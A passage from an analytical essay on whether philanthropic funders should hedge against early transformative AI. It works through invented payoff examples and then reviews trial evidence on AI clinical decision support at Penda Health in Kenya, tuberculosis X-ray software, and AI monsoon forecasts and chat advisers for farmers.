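Chris_Conrad also urges grantmakers to look for projects that could do 10 to 100 times as much good as their usual grants if transformative AI comes soon. Those projects might do little otherwise, so they would be bets on early arrival. They could hedge a portfolio that depended on late arrival, but they would not be robust.

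"Hedge" also has a looser use. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord recommends that governments and civil society hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He suspects that some people who already work on AI risks have gone further and are betting on early arrival.

### A worked example

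The figures below are invented. They show the good done by each $100, in arbitrary units, in a simplified world where transformative AI arrives either early or late. The expected value assumes a 40% chance of early arrival. Regret is how much less good a choice does than the best single use of the money in the same case. The last column gives the larger of the two regrets.

| Use of $100 | Early arrival | Late arrival | Expected value | Largest regret |
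|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| AI tools | 14 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Postponing | 2 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Half AI tools, half postponing | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Bed nets do equally well whether advanced AI arrives early or late, because the children they save go on living. The AI tools do best if early arrival lets clinics build on them quickly, and they do badly if they have to compete for decades with cheaper ways of improving health. Postponed money does badly if advanced AI arrives early, because there is little left for it to do by then. If advanced AI arrives late, the money has time to grow and can support better programmes.

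A funder who had planned only to postpone could use AI tools as a hedge. Moving half of the money into tools would raise the result from 2 to 8 if AI arrives early and lower it from 12 to 8 if AI arrives late. This is a perfect hedge, since the funder does the same amount of good in either case. If the chance of early arrival is 40%, the hedge and postponing everything both have an expected value of 8.

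But the funder could have bought bed nets and got 10 in both cases. On a budget of $100 million, the perfect hedge does 8 million units of good and the nets do 10 million. The hedge removes all the uncertainty about the result, but it does a fifth less good than the nets.

Tools beat nets only if the chance of early arrival is above 60%, and postponing beats nets only if it is below 20%. Nets have the highest expected value between those points, so a funder whose estimate falls in that range would not need to settle the timelines debate before choosing. Ord's estimate is close to the bottom of the range. Nets also have the smallest worst-case regret, at 4, which would appeal to a funder who distrusts all the forecasts.

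A funder who buys only nets has no timeline risk for AI tools to offset. Adding tools to that portfolio would make the results less certain and lower the expected value from 10 towards 8. If vaccinated children also benefit no matter when AI arrives, most of the Gates Foundation's health work may need no hedge. Its slower projects might need one, such as a drug discovery programme that AI would overtake.

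Whether AI tools are a hedge depends on the assumed payoffs. If early arrival made today's tools obsolete almost at once, their payoff in that case might be 3 instead of 14. They would then do worse than nets in both cases, so no view about timelines could justify choosing them. If MacAskill is right about postponing, saved money would do extremely well under early arrival, and tools that also did well in that case could not hedge it.

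### Why hedge at all?

A funder who wants the most expected good should choose the nets. Making the result steadier doesn't in itself save more lives, so a funder needs another reason to accept less good on average.

Diminishing returns are a reason to divide money among programs. Suppose that nets produce 10 units of good per $100 for the first $60 million, but only 7 after that because the remaining nets go to places with less malaria. If AI tools produce an expected 8 units per $100, a funder with $100 million should spend $60 million on nets and the rest on AI tools. This produces an expected 9.2 million units, compared with 8.8 million from nets alone.

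*Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how Coefficient Giving applies the same logic to its own budget. The funder tries to divide its health money so that the last dollar does about as much good through GiveWell's recommendations as through its own grants. It thinks the value of extra dollars falls more slowly at GiveWell, so it sends more money there when its budget grows.

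But none of this makes the tools a hedge. The funder in the invented case should buy them even if they were certain to produce 8 units whenever AI arrived. Diminishing returns justify a hedge only if the value of doing more good depends on how much has already been done. That is plausible for income, since another $100 helps a poor family more than a rich one, but much less plausible for lives, since saving a tenth child matters as much as saving the first.

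Some philosophers think it is reasonable to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, argues that wanting to avoid risk can be a good reason to divide money between charities. One rule for weighting bad outcomes more heavily starts with the worst outcome and adds the possible gain multiplied by the square of its probability. Under this rule, AI tools score 4 + 0.16 × 10 = 5.6. Postponing also scores 5.6, while splitting the money equally between the two scores 8. The hedge is now much better than either option alone, but nets still score 10.

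Snowden (2019) disagrees about risk. In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, he argues that people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when they choose on behalf of others. His view seems stronger for a health funder, because a patient who dies as a result of the funder choosing a safer but less effective programme gains nothing from a more predictable total benefit. Snowden accepts that donors can still have reasons to support several charities in more complicated, realistic situations.

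The two people who wrote Coefficient Giving's announcements disagree on a similar question. One sees some extra value in supporting GiveWell's safer grants alongside the organisation's riskier ones, even if the safer grants were slightly less cost-effective. The other thinks the comparison of returns already accounts for the benefits.

Buchak also defends ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles with unknown odds. This fits AI timelines well, because informed people disagree so much about the probabilities. Suppose a funder thinks the chance of early arrival could be anything from 20% to 60%. As the chance rises across that range, the expected value of the AI tools rises from 6 to 10 and that of postponing falls from 10 to 6. Splitting the money equally between them gives 8 throughout, which protects the funder from misjudging the odds. Nets give 10 throughout, so they offer the same protection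 without lowering the expected value.

Learning is probably the best reason to put some money into options that look worse today. Suppose the expected 8 units from AI tools is the average of two equally likely results, 13 and 3, depending on whether health workers act on the warnings. If a trial could show which was right, the funder would then buy tools if they produced 13 and nets if they did not, for an average of 11.5. That is 1.5 more than the 10 from buying nets without a trial. If $100 million of later spending depended on the result, the trial would be worth as much as $15 million of nets.

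A trial adds nothing to a funder's later decisions if the funder would buy the tools, or reject them, whatever the result. To be useful, it also has to finish before the tool is out of date. A funder may learn as much from a few well-measured grants as from a national programme, so learning is a better reason for small or staged spending than for a very large commitment.

Learning when AI will arrive would also be valuable. A funder who learned this before spending anything would fund tools in one case and postpone in the other, for an expected 12.8 units. But Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to disappear until the events are upon us. If he is right, a funder cannot count on knowing the timeline before it chooses.

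### If early arrival ends in catastrophe

The example so far assumes that people survive the early arrival of AI. If AI killed most of them, or destroyed the health systems they depend on, nearly all the later benefits of a grant would disappear, including the years that children it had already saved would otherwise have lived.

Suppose half of the 40% chance of early arrival is a chance of catastrophe, in which nets and AI tools each produce 1 unit before the disaster and postponed money produces nothing. The expected value of nets falls from 10 to 8.2, postponing falls from 8 to 7.6, and AI tools fall from 8 to 5.4. The tools lose most because they did the most good when early arrival went well. Postponing loses least because it would have done little good in early arrival anyway. The half-and-half plan is no longer a perfect hedge, since it does almost nothing in the catastrophe.

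Fast projects look better when a catastrophe is possible. Pain relief that produced 6 units of benefit immediately would keep its full value with or without a catastrophe. But nets that produced 10 units without a catastrophe and 1 with it would still be the better choice unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded 44%. A funder would need to be very pessimistic to choose pain relief over the extra years of life that nets provide.

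A grant for a clinic tool cannot compensate for a catastrophe, and money that reduced the risk of one might do far more good. For that reason, a reader named Dicentra asked Chris_Conrad why a grantmaker with short timelines would stay in another field. Conrad agreed that grantmakers should consider moving, but thought many would be worse at choosing AI grants than people with years of experience in the field.

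Even a funder who did switch would not necessarily focus on the earliest dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that funders should weigh the probability of each timeline by how much good their money could do in it. Early arrival may be more dangerous, but it leaves less time to build organisations that can use large sums. The paper tentatively suggests that money for preventing an AI takeover does the most good if AI research becomes fully automated towards the later end of a two-to-ten-year range. Health funders need to do the same weighing, so a 40% chance of early arrival doesn't mean that 40% of the budget should go to projects designed for it.

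### The numbers a funder needs

With a 40% chance of early arrival and no catastrophe, AI tools would match nets if their late payoff rose from 4 to about 7.3. If it stayed at 4, their early payoff would have to rise from 14 to 19. To replace these invented figures with real ones, a funder would need estimates of:

- **The tools' benefits today.** Trials have to show how much patients, farmers and pupils gain, at what full cost, and how those gains compare with the ones from nets and other proven programmes.
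- **What survives an advance in AI.** The tools' early payoff depends on how much of the data, equipment and training clinics can reuse, and on how much poor countries gain from adopting better models sooner.
- **Additionality.** If companies or governments would have paid for half of the benefits anyway, the grant's payoffs fall from 14 and 4 to 7 and 2, and the tools do worse than nets whenever AI arrives.
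- **The odds.** The funder needs a range of probabilities for early arrival, and a separate one for whether it would end in catastrophe.
- **The rest of the portfolio.** The funder also has to estimate how its vaccines, schools and savings would fare in early arrival.

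## Do AI tools improve patients' health today?

AI Consult, the tool that checks health workers' notes in Nairobi, helps its users write better notes and treatment plans, but researchers have not shown that it makes patients healthier. The results of the main trial, published in June 2026, are consistent with either a modest benefit or none. Studies of other health tools more often measure what a tool detects or recommends than what happens to patients afterwards.

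### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has completed a three-year diploma and often has no senior colleague to consult. Clinical officers type their notes into an electronic records system, and AI Consult runs inside it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the steps:

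1. The officer fills in part of the record, such as the patient's complaint, test orders, diagnosis or medicines, and moves on to another field.
2. The system sends the notes so far to a language model. It adds instructions that summarise Kenyan guidelines, describe Penda's clinics and give examples of minor and serious problems.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, usually within about three seconds.
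4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.
5. The officer decides what to do. If the officer changes the record, the model checks it again.

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri described seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert from the tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard an abnormal sound. A specialist then confirmed a heart defect.

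Penda needed several attempts to make the tool usable. The first version, launched in February 2024, gave advice only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then tried having the tool check the notes when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that officers could not realistically fill. Another clinic network could buy the same model but would have to repeat much of this work.

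### The 2025 quality study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of its 15 clinics in Nairobi County. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits and asked 108 doctors to rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666, without telling the doctors which clinicians had the tool.

After a one-month introduction, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, 32% fewer errors in taking patients' histories and 10% fewer in choosing tests than those without it. The tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits, which implies that raters saw treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without it and 49% with it. Those rates are high partly because "treatment" included advice and follow-up plans as well as medicines. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained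 an error.

During the tool's introductory month, treatment errors were only about 4% lower, which could easily be chance. Penda then coached clinicians, recruited enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and told each user how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among users. It stayed around 40% in the comparison group, where the model checked notes without showing its alerts. The 13% reduction therefore came from the software and active management together. A funder who paid only for the software might get a result closer to the first month's.

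Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among users, with no similar fall in the comparison group. If clinicians retain what they learned, some of the benefit could continue without the tool.

The study could not show that AI Consult improved patients' health, mainly because the raters judged clinicians' notes and never met the patients. A fuller note can make the same care look better, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, its users' notes had a median length of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group.

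Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, but fewer than 40% responded. Among those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

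OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked at OpenAI or Penda. These ties are another reason to want a more independent test.

### The 2026 trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported that test in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine*. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool, but had no role in designing or analysing the trial.

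The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who learned something from the tool would still know it when treating patients without the tool. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Their main analysis covered 9,347, excluding patients they could not follow up and some who had seen more than one officer.

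The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher-level facility, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two Kenyan family doctors then judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used AI Consult.

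| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were 23% lower with the tool, an odds ratio of 0.77. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool might have cut the odds of failure by 45% or raised them by 8%.

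The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Because that range includes no effect, the trial doesn't settle whether the tool works. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it had too few patients to confirm a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

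A tool like this may have little room to improve short-term health. Many primary-care patients have conditions that clear up on their own, as Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A better diagnosis won't change much for someone who would have recovered within a week anyway. It could matter a great deal for Njeri's patient with the heart defect, but such patients are rare, and some of the benefits would come long after day 14.

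The trial may also have understated the benefit. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could share what they had learned, and a software error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to AI Consult. The trial began only four days after the quality study ended, so some officers without the tool may have picked up habits from it earlier. But the researchers lost track of 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. If many of the missing patients had gone elsewhere because they were still ill, the trial would have overstated the tool's benefit.

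### Why the adjusted result points the other way

Before adjustment, patients in the AI group did slightly worse, with an odds ratio of about 1.08. After adjustment they did better. Both figures can be correct if the two groups' patients went to different clinics, as in this invented example:

| Treatment failures | With tool | Without tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, milder cases | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
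| Clinic B, harder cases | 64 of 2,000 (3.2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool prevents a fifth of failures at each clinic. It still looks worse overall because half of the patients treated with it attend Clinic B, compared with a quarter of the other patients. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion.

The trial's actual groups were uneven in this way. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI Consult saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because the article reports the number of patients at each clinic but not the number of failures. Differences between individual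 officers could also have contributed, since chance is less likely to even out differences among 103 officers than among thousands of patients.

The adjusted figure is the better guide, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment deserves some caution. Agweyu and colleagues also estimated the effect at each clinic, and 14 of the 16 estimates favoured the tool. Their statistical model pulls each estimate towards the average for all the clinics, so this is weaker support than 16 independent estimates would provide.

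### Better plans and unused advice

The trial gave clearer results on the quality of care, at least as recorded in visit notes. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes. If half of treatment plans had been appropriate without the tool, a 71% increase in the odds would raise that share to about 63%.

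Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in specific decisions: whether officers used antibiotics correctly, gave malaria drugs without a positive test, diagnosed high blood pressure or spotted malnutrition in young children. Some of these comparisons involved very few patients. For example, only 59 patients in the whole trial received malaria drugs.

Running the model cost about $0.04 per patient, not counting software development, training, coaching and officers' time. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 per patient lower with the tool, possibly because officers chose cheaper ones. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, but in the trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

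Officers often failed to use good advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases, at least 634 of which must have involved advice it considered safe and appropriate.

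Some officers may have had good reasons that they didn't record in the notes, such as a patient refusing a test or being unable to pay for it. Even so, the figures suggest that Penda could get more from the tool by persuading officers to act on it, as it did in 2025.

If clinicians followed the tool more often, that would also carry risks, because some of its advice is dangerous. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda was still using the first version. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the tool led the clinician to remove a risk that had been in the original notes. By this count, the tool did more good than harm, but by a much narrower margin than its 99%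 agreement with local guidelines would suggest. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), follow-up confirmed that no patients were harmed.

### A check by doctors who saw the patients

In both Penda studies, doctors judged the quality of care by reading notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested in Kano, Nigeria, whether doctors who had examined the patients themselves would agree with judgments based on notes.

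Community health workers at two clinics saw 660 patients and wrote a plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A doctor then examined each patient separately, provided the actual treatment, and rated the health worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which. An early software error disrupted the random order of the plans, so the ratings cover fewer patients. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia.

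The health workers said the tool helped them give better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the doctors who had examined the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans and almost as many of the revised ones. The share of plans with missing medicines fell from about 38% to 36%, while useless tests became more common. There was also weak evidence that the tool prevented a few of the most harmful plans.

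Abaluck and colleagues also had senior doctors review 59 cases from the notes alone. The cases were chosen because the original plan looked harmful or because the revision had changed the expected harm a lot. The reviewers found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 48% of the revised ones, but the doctors who had examined these patients saw no clear improvement from the revisions.

It isn't clear who was right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, for whom the tool recommended more treatment. The senior reviewers may have understood the long-term risks better, but the treating doctors may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the drugs.

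The laboratory results, which did not depend on anyone's opinion, were mixed. The tool led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. They also dropped one that would have been positive, because a health worker misapplied the advice. They added 42 tests for anaemia and urinary infections, only two of which were positive.

The Nigerian study is limited because the health workers knew their plans would not affect the patient, and because the model commented on a finished plan instead of giving alerts throughout the visit. It is still a reason to discount the improvements in notes at Penda. Some of those improvements probably reflect better care, but a 13% fall in errors found in notes may not mean a 13% fall in errors that hurt patients.

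### Tuberculosis X-rays and pregnancy scans

Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis has stronger support from health authorities. It gives each X-ray a score, and people who score above a chosen threshold then get a test that can confirm the disease. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a review of studies published up to 2026, the World Health Organization recommends the software in some settings for people aged 15 and over. The review found it about as good as human readers at detecting tuberculosis.

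*Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* reports that leading AI products detect 86–91% of tuberculosis cases in the African settings where researchers have validated them. Some can work without an internet connection or an on-site radiologist, which poor countries often lack.

*Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology* (Reither et al., July 2026) reports a trial that compared the X-ray software alone with a two-step approach that added a blood test for inflammation. The researchers screened people in communities in South Africa and Lesotho, including some without typical symptoms (Swiss TPH, *AI-powered X-ray screening proves to be an effective and economical tool*, 2026). The two-step approach found fewer cases and cost more. Reither and colleagues concluded that the software alone could be effective and economically viable where tuberculosis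 is common.

This evidence bears more directly on health than evidence of better notes does, because doctors can cure most tuberculosis once they find it. But the trial compared two ways of using the same software, so it does not show how many lives the software saves compared with ordinary screening. Patients benefit only if they get the confirming test and finish treatment.

The gap between detection and treatment can be wider in pregnancy. Under Development, a blog about poor countries' prospects with AI, notes that AI-enabled ultrasound now lets a midwife identify a high-risk pregnancy without a scanning specialist. If an emergency follows, the woman still has to reach a hospital with a surgeon and a blood supply in time. A funder may save more lives by paying for transport as well as the scanner, or by choosing places where a good hospital is already within reach.

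### When tools meet new populations

A tool that works well where its developers tested it can do badly elsewhere. Under Development reports that a tuberculosis model validated in other places flagged only about 25% of abnormal X-rays in a South African screening study. It also describes a skin app whose developers reported roughly 70% accuracy on mostly light-skinned patients. When researchers tried the app on dark skin in Uganda, its top five suggestions included the correct diagnosis only 17% of the time, and never for fungal infections, the most common condition in the sample.

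The blog names neither product and gives few details of the studies, so its examples are best read as warnings about what can happen. The South African result should also be compared cautiously with the 86–91% that other tools achieved. Old scars or another lung disease can make an X-ray abnormal, so missing 75% of abnormal X-rays is not the same as missing 75% of tuberculosis cases. Results also depend on the threshold for flagging an X-ray, since a clinic that sets it high will send fewer healthy people for further tests but miss more sick people.

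The review of tuberculosis software recommends that clinics set the threshold locally, because performance varies with the product, the patients and the image quality. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (2026) tests seven products on patients from seven countries, including South Africa and Uganda, and should help buyers choose between them.

The skin app's problem is harder to fix, because no threshold can make up for conditions and skin tones that were rare in the training data. In a more recent example from Under Development, general AI models from 2025 scored below 20% on West African images of diseases such as leprosy and yaws. Language models may have a milder version of the problem. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* notes that their scores differ between African medical questions and questions based on the American licensing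 exam.

Funders should therefore pay for a local test before a national launch. The test could be much smaller than the Penda trial, because a few hundred patients would be enough to reveal a failure as large as the one in Uganda.

### Would a newer model do better?

The trial tested GPT-4o, which was out of date by the time the results appeared. OpenAI already had more capable models almost a year earlier, in July 2025, when Korom and colleagues released their study. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and describe their result as a benchmark for its time.

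A stronger model could catch more mistakes. In the 2025 study, doctors found treatment errors in about a third of the visits where AI Consult's final rating of the treatment was green. Officers might also take more notice if the alerts were more relevant. Njeri told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they are seldom wrong.

Speed is less of an obstacle than it was. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because it had found that quick feedback mattered more than the extra accuracy of models that reason for longer. A newer model that is both fast and accurate would avoid that trade-off, and Penda could switch to it easily because AI Consult works with any general-purpose model.

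But some of the trial's largest problems were outside the model. Officers left most of the red-alert advice at least partly unused, although the panel considered more than 90% of it safe and appropriate. Better advice alone might not change that. A model also can't correct for a symptom that nobody asked about. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* makes this point about medical benchmarks, which usually supply a complete history compiled by an expert. Real patients may be frightened, leave things out or struggle to describe what is wrong, so higher benchmark scores may overstate how much a newer model would help them.

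Abaluck and colleagues tested part of this idea by giving their model the doctor's description of each patient instead of the health worker's, then asking it to comment again on the health worker's plan. The model's advice on laboratory tests moved somewhat closer to the doctor's decisions, but its advice on prescriptions barely changed. It still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's. Fuller notes helped only a little, which leaves a lot of room for a better model to improve the advice, if the doctors' decisions are a good standard.

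A different kind of tool might help patients more than putting a newer model in the existing one. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025), for instance, describes a study of a voice assistant that Nigerian community health workers could consult on demand. A tool that talked to patients directly could ask the missing questions itself, though it would bring new risks.

How much an AI tool helps may depend as much on the clinic as on the model. Penda already had regular audits, feedback for clinicians and good digital records. In 2019 and 2020 it introduced simple software with fixed rules for common conditions, alongside other improvements, and adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. That left less for AI Consult to fix. A rural public clinic could have much more to gain, but if it keeps its records on paper, it would first need computers, reliable power and a records system. Much of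 the benefit might then come from ordinary software rather than AI.

Measuring how much a newer model helps would require another trial, which would be hard to finish before the model is outdated. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. If the same share of patients were eligible and consented as in the 2025 study, enrolling 139,000 patients would take about nine months, and developers would probably have released better models by then. Penda could instead keep assigning officers at random while it upgrades the model, and follow patients through routine records. This would measure the effect of a tool that keeps improving, which is closer to what a funder would be paying for.

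## Do AI tools help farmers and pupils today?

Pupils who used AI tutoring tools scored higher in several randomised trials, including three in West Africa. But pupils took most of the tests soon after the lessons, and some got extra practice as well as AI. In farming, the best trial tested a monsoon forecast that did not come from the AI models now in use. A chat adviser for farmers has been installed more than a million times, but developers of such tools have mostly measured use and satisfaction rather than harvests.

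A forecast gives farmers information that nobody in their village could have known, while a chat adviser mostly passes on what agronomists already recommend. Good results for one are therefore weak evidence that the other works.

### AI monsoon forecasts in India

In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the rains would start, up to four weeks ahead, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*. The messages went to farmers in 13 states. Precision Development (2025), the nonprofit that led the design of the messages, calls this the world's largest targeted delivery of AI weather forecasts to farmers.

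Researchers usually score weather models on general measures of accuracy. For this programme, they tested how well AI models predicted a monsoon start date that matters for planting, using past data the models had not been trained on. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) reports that the models could predict this date for whole regions weeks in advance. The 2025 forecasts also captured an unusual pause of several weeks in the monsoon's advance. One good season is weak evidence of accuracy, so the tests on past data matter more.

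The monsoon's start date matters because farmers have to make planting decisions before they know it. In the Indian state of Telangana, the average landholding is one hectare and the monsoon brings 80% of the year's rain, according to *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Early rain means a longer growing season, which favours cotton and other cash crops. A monsoon that arrives three weeks late cuts cotton yields by roughly 5–9% and rice yields by 2–3%, according to *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes.

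Some farmers expect the rain to come four weeks earlier than others do. Those who wrongly expect early rain may plant too much and lose the investment, while those who wrongly expect late rain may leave good land empty. An accurate forecast should lead the first group to plant less and the second to plant more, and it should change nothing for farmers who were already right.

### What an accurate forecast is worth

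Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *The value of forecasts*, tested a monsoon forecast with farmers in Telangana in 2022. They randomly assigned 100 villages to receive the forecast, 50 to receive insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 to a comparison group. The forecast reached farmers in early May, about 40 days before the rains. According to the forecast, the monsoon would probably start between 11 and 19 June, a dry spell would follow, and continuous rain would begin after 29 June.

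Farmers responded much as expected. Those who had been too optimistic planted 22% less land than similar farmers in the comparison villages. Those who had been too pessimistic planted about 21% more, spent 31% more on their farms and were a third more likely to grow a crop for sale. Farmers who had expected roughly the right date changed little.

Insurance also led farmers to invest more, but this was less useful because the increase came mainly from optimists, and the forecast would have given them reason to cut back.

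The optimists' profits were about $400 lower, more than their reduced planting would explain, and the pessimists' profits were no higher despite their extra investment. Heavy floods in July destroyed many crops, especially the valuable ones the pessimists had planted. Among farmers whom the floods missed, profits moved in the expected directions, but Burlig and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence.

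Food consumption per person was 7% higher in the forecast villages, and an overall index of welfare was 0.06 standard deviations higher. Both results are only just statistically significant. The forecast may have helped in ways that farm profits don't capture, for instance by leading optimistic farmers to move into other business, but the estimates for that are too imprecise to tell.

The trial covered one season, in which the forecast was right. J-PAL reports that the method is right about 73% of the time when judged against the past fifty years. If a wrong forecast reduced food consumption by as much as a right one raised it, the average gain would be about 3% instead of 7%.

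The trial also did not test the AI models that India used in 2025. Its forecast came from a method that the Potsdam Institute, a German climate research centre, had developed by 2016. The method is especially accurate over Telangana. AI could still help a great deal by producing good forecasts for places that lack them. Before the trial, the only widely available forecast of the monsoon's start was for Kerala, where the start date is largely unrelated to start dates in the rest of India.

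### Can a text message do the same?

In Telangana, the researchers surveyed farmers in person and worked with a respected crop research institute so that farmers would trust the forecast. Text messages are easier to ignore than this kind of contact, and a review by the Innovation Commission (2025) describes a trial in Maharashtra, India, in which texts about weather and market prices did not change farmers' behaviour. In Colombia, similar messages reduced labour costs by about $103 per farmer, but the estimate is imprecise.

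Texts are so cheap that sending them could be worthwhile even if only a few farmers acted on them. But multiplying the Telangana results by 38 million would greatly overstate what is known. A University of Chicago page about the programme cites research by the university as finding that early forecasts "nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes". If this refers to the Telangana trial, it is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which no group of farmers had clearly higher farm profits.

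Better evidence may be coming. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* describes a 2024 pilot that sent forecasts of total seasonal rainfall to 8.6 million farmers in five states. Farmers in 21 districts of Telangana also received forecasts of the monsoon's start. According to Precision Development's *Monsoon forecast dissemination 2024*, the researchers randomised the delivery of these forecasts by sub-district and plan to measure farmers' decisions, production and household finances. Precision Development has also registered a study of the 2025 AI forecasts.

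### Chat advisers for farmers

The Gates Foundation and the German aid agency GIZ supported five AI farm advisers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, explain how they work:

1. A farmer asks a question by phone call, WhatsApp message or app.
2. If the farmer spoke, software turns the speech into text and translates it.
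3. A language model looks up relevant farming guidance and may add data on weather, soil or market prices.
4. The software translates the answer back and can read it aloud.

In a study of 800 farmers, the share who would warmly recommend the service was about 60 percentage points higher than the share who were critical of it. That is an excellent satisfaction score, but farmers can be satisfied with a service that doesn't improve their harvests.

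The largest of these tools may be FarmerChat, from the nonprofit Digital Green, which works in Kenya, India and Ethiopia. It has more than 1.1 million installs, and 70% of active users say they have adopted a practice it recommended, according to The Agency Fund's *Agency Fund Accelerator*. The number of farmers this represents depends on how many users are active. If one in ten people who installed the app were active, about 77,000 farmers, or 7% of installs, would be reporting this. Some of them would have adopted the practice anyway, and it might not have raised their yields.

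Digital Green has also noticed that farmers often test FarmerChat by asking it questions they can already answer. That seems sensible, since Rethink Priorities warns that a model trained mostly on Western crop diseases will probably misdiagnose local ones.

Smaller studies give some idea of what makes farmers use and trust these tools. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a WhatsApp assistant connected to sensors in farmers' fields. It can warn a cotton grower that the soil is too dry and that no rain is due for five days, so it offers new information as well as standard advice. Farmers who had a dashboard of the same kind of data for 15 days had mostly stopped looking at it by the second week. They then had the chatbot for 15 days and used it almost daily. But the test was short, and the chatbot always came last, after farmers had had a month to get used to the project.

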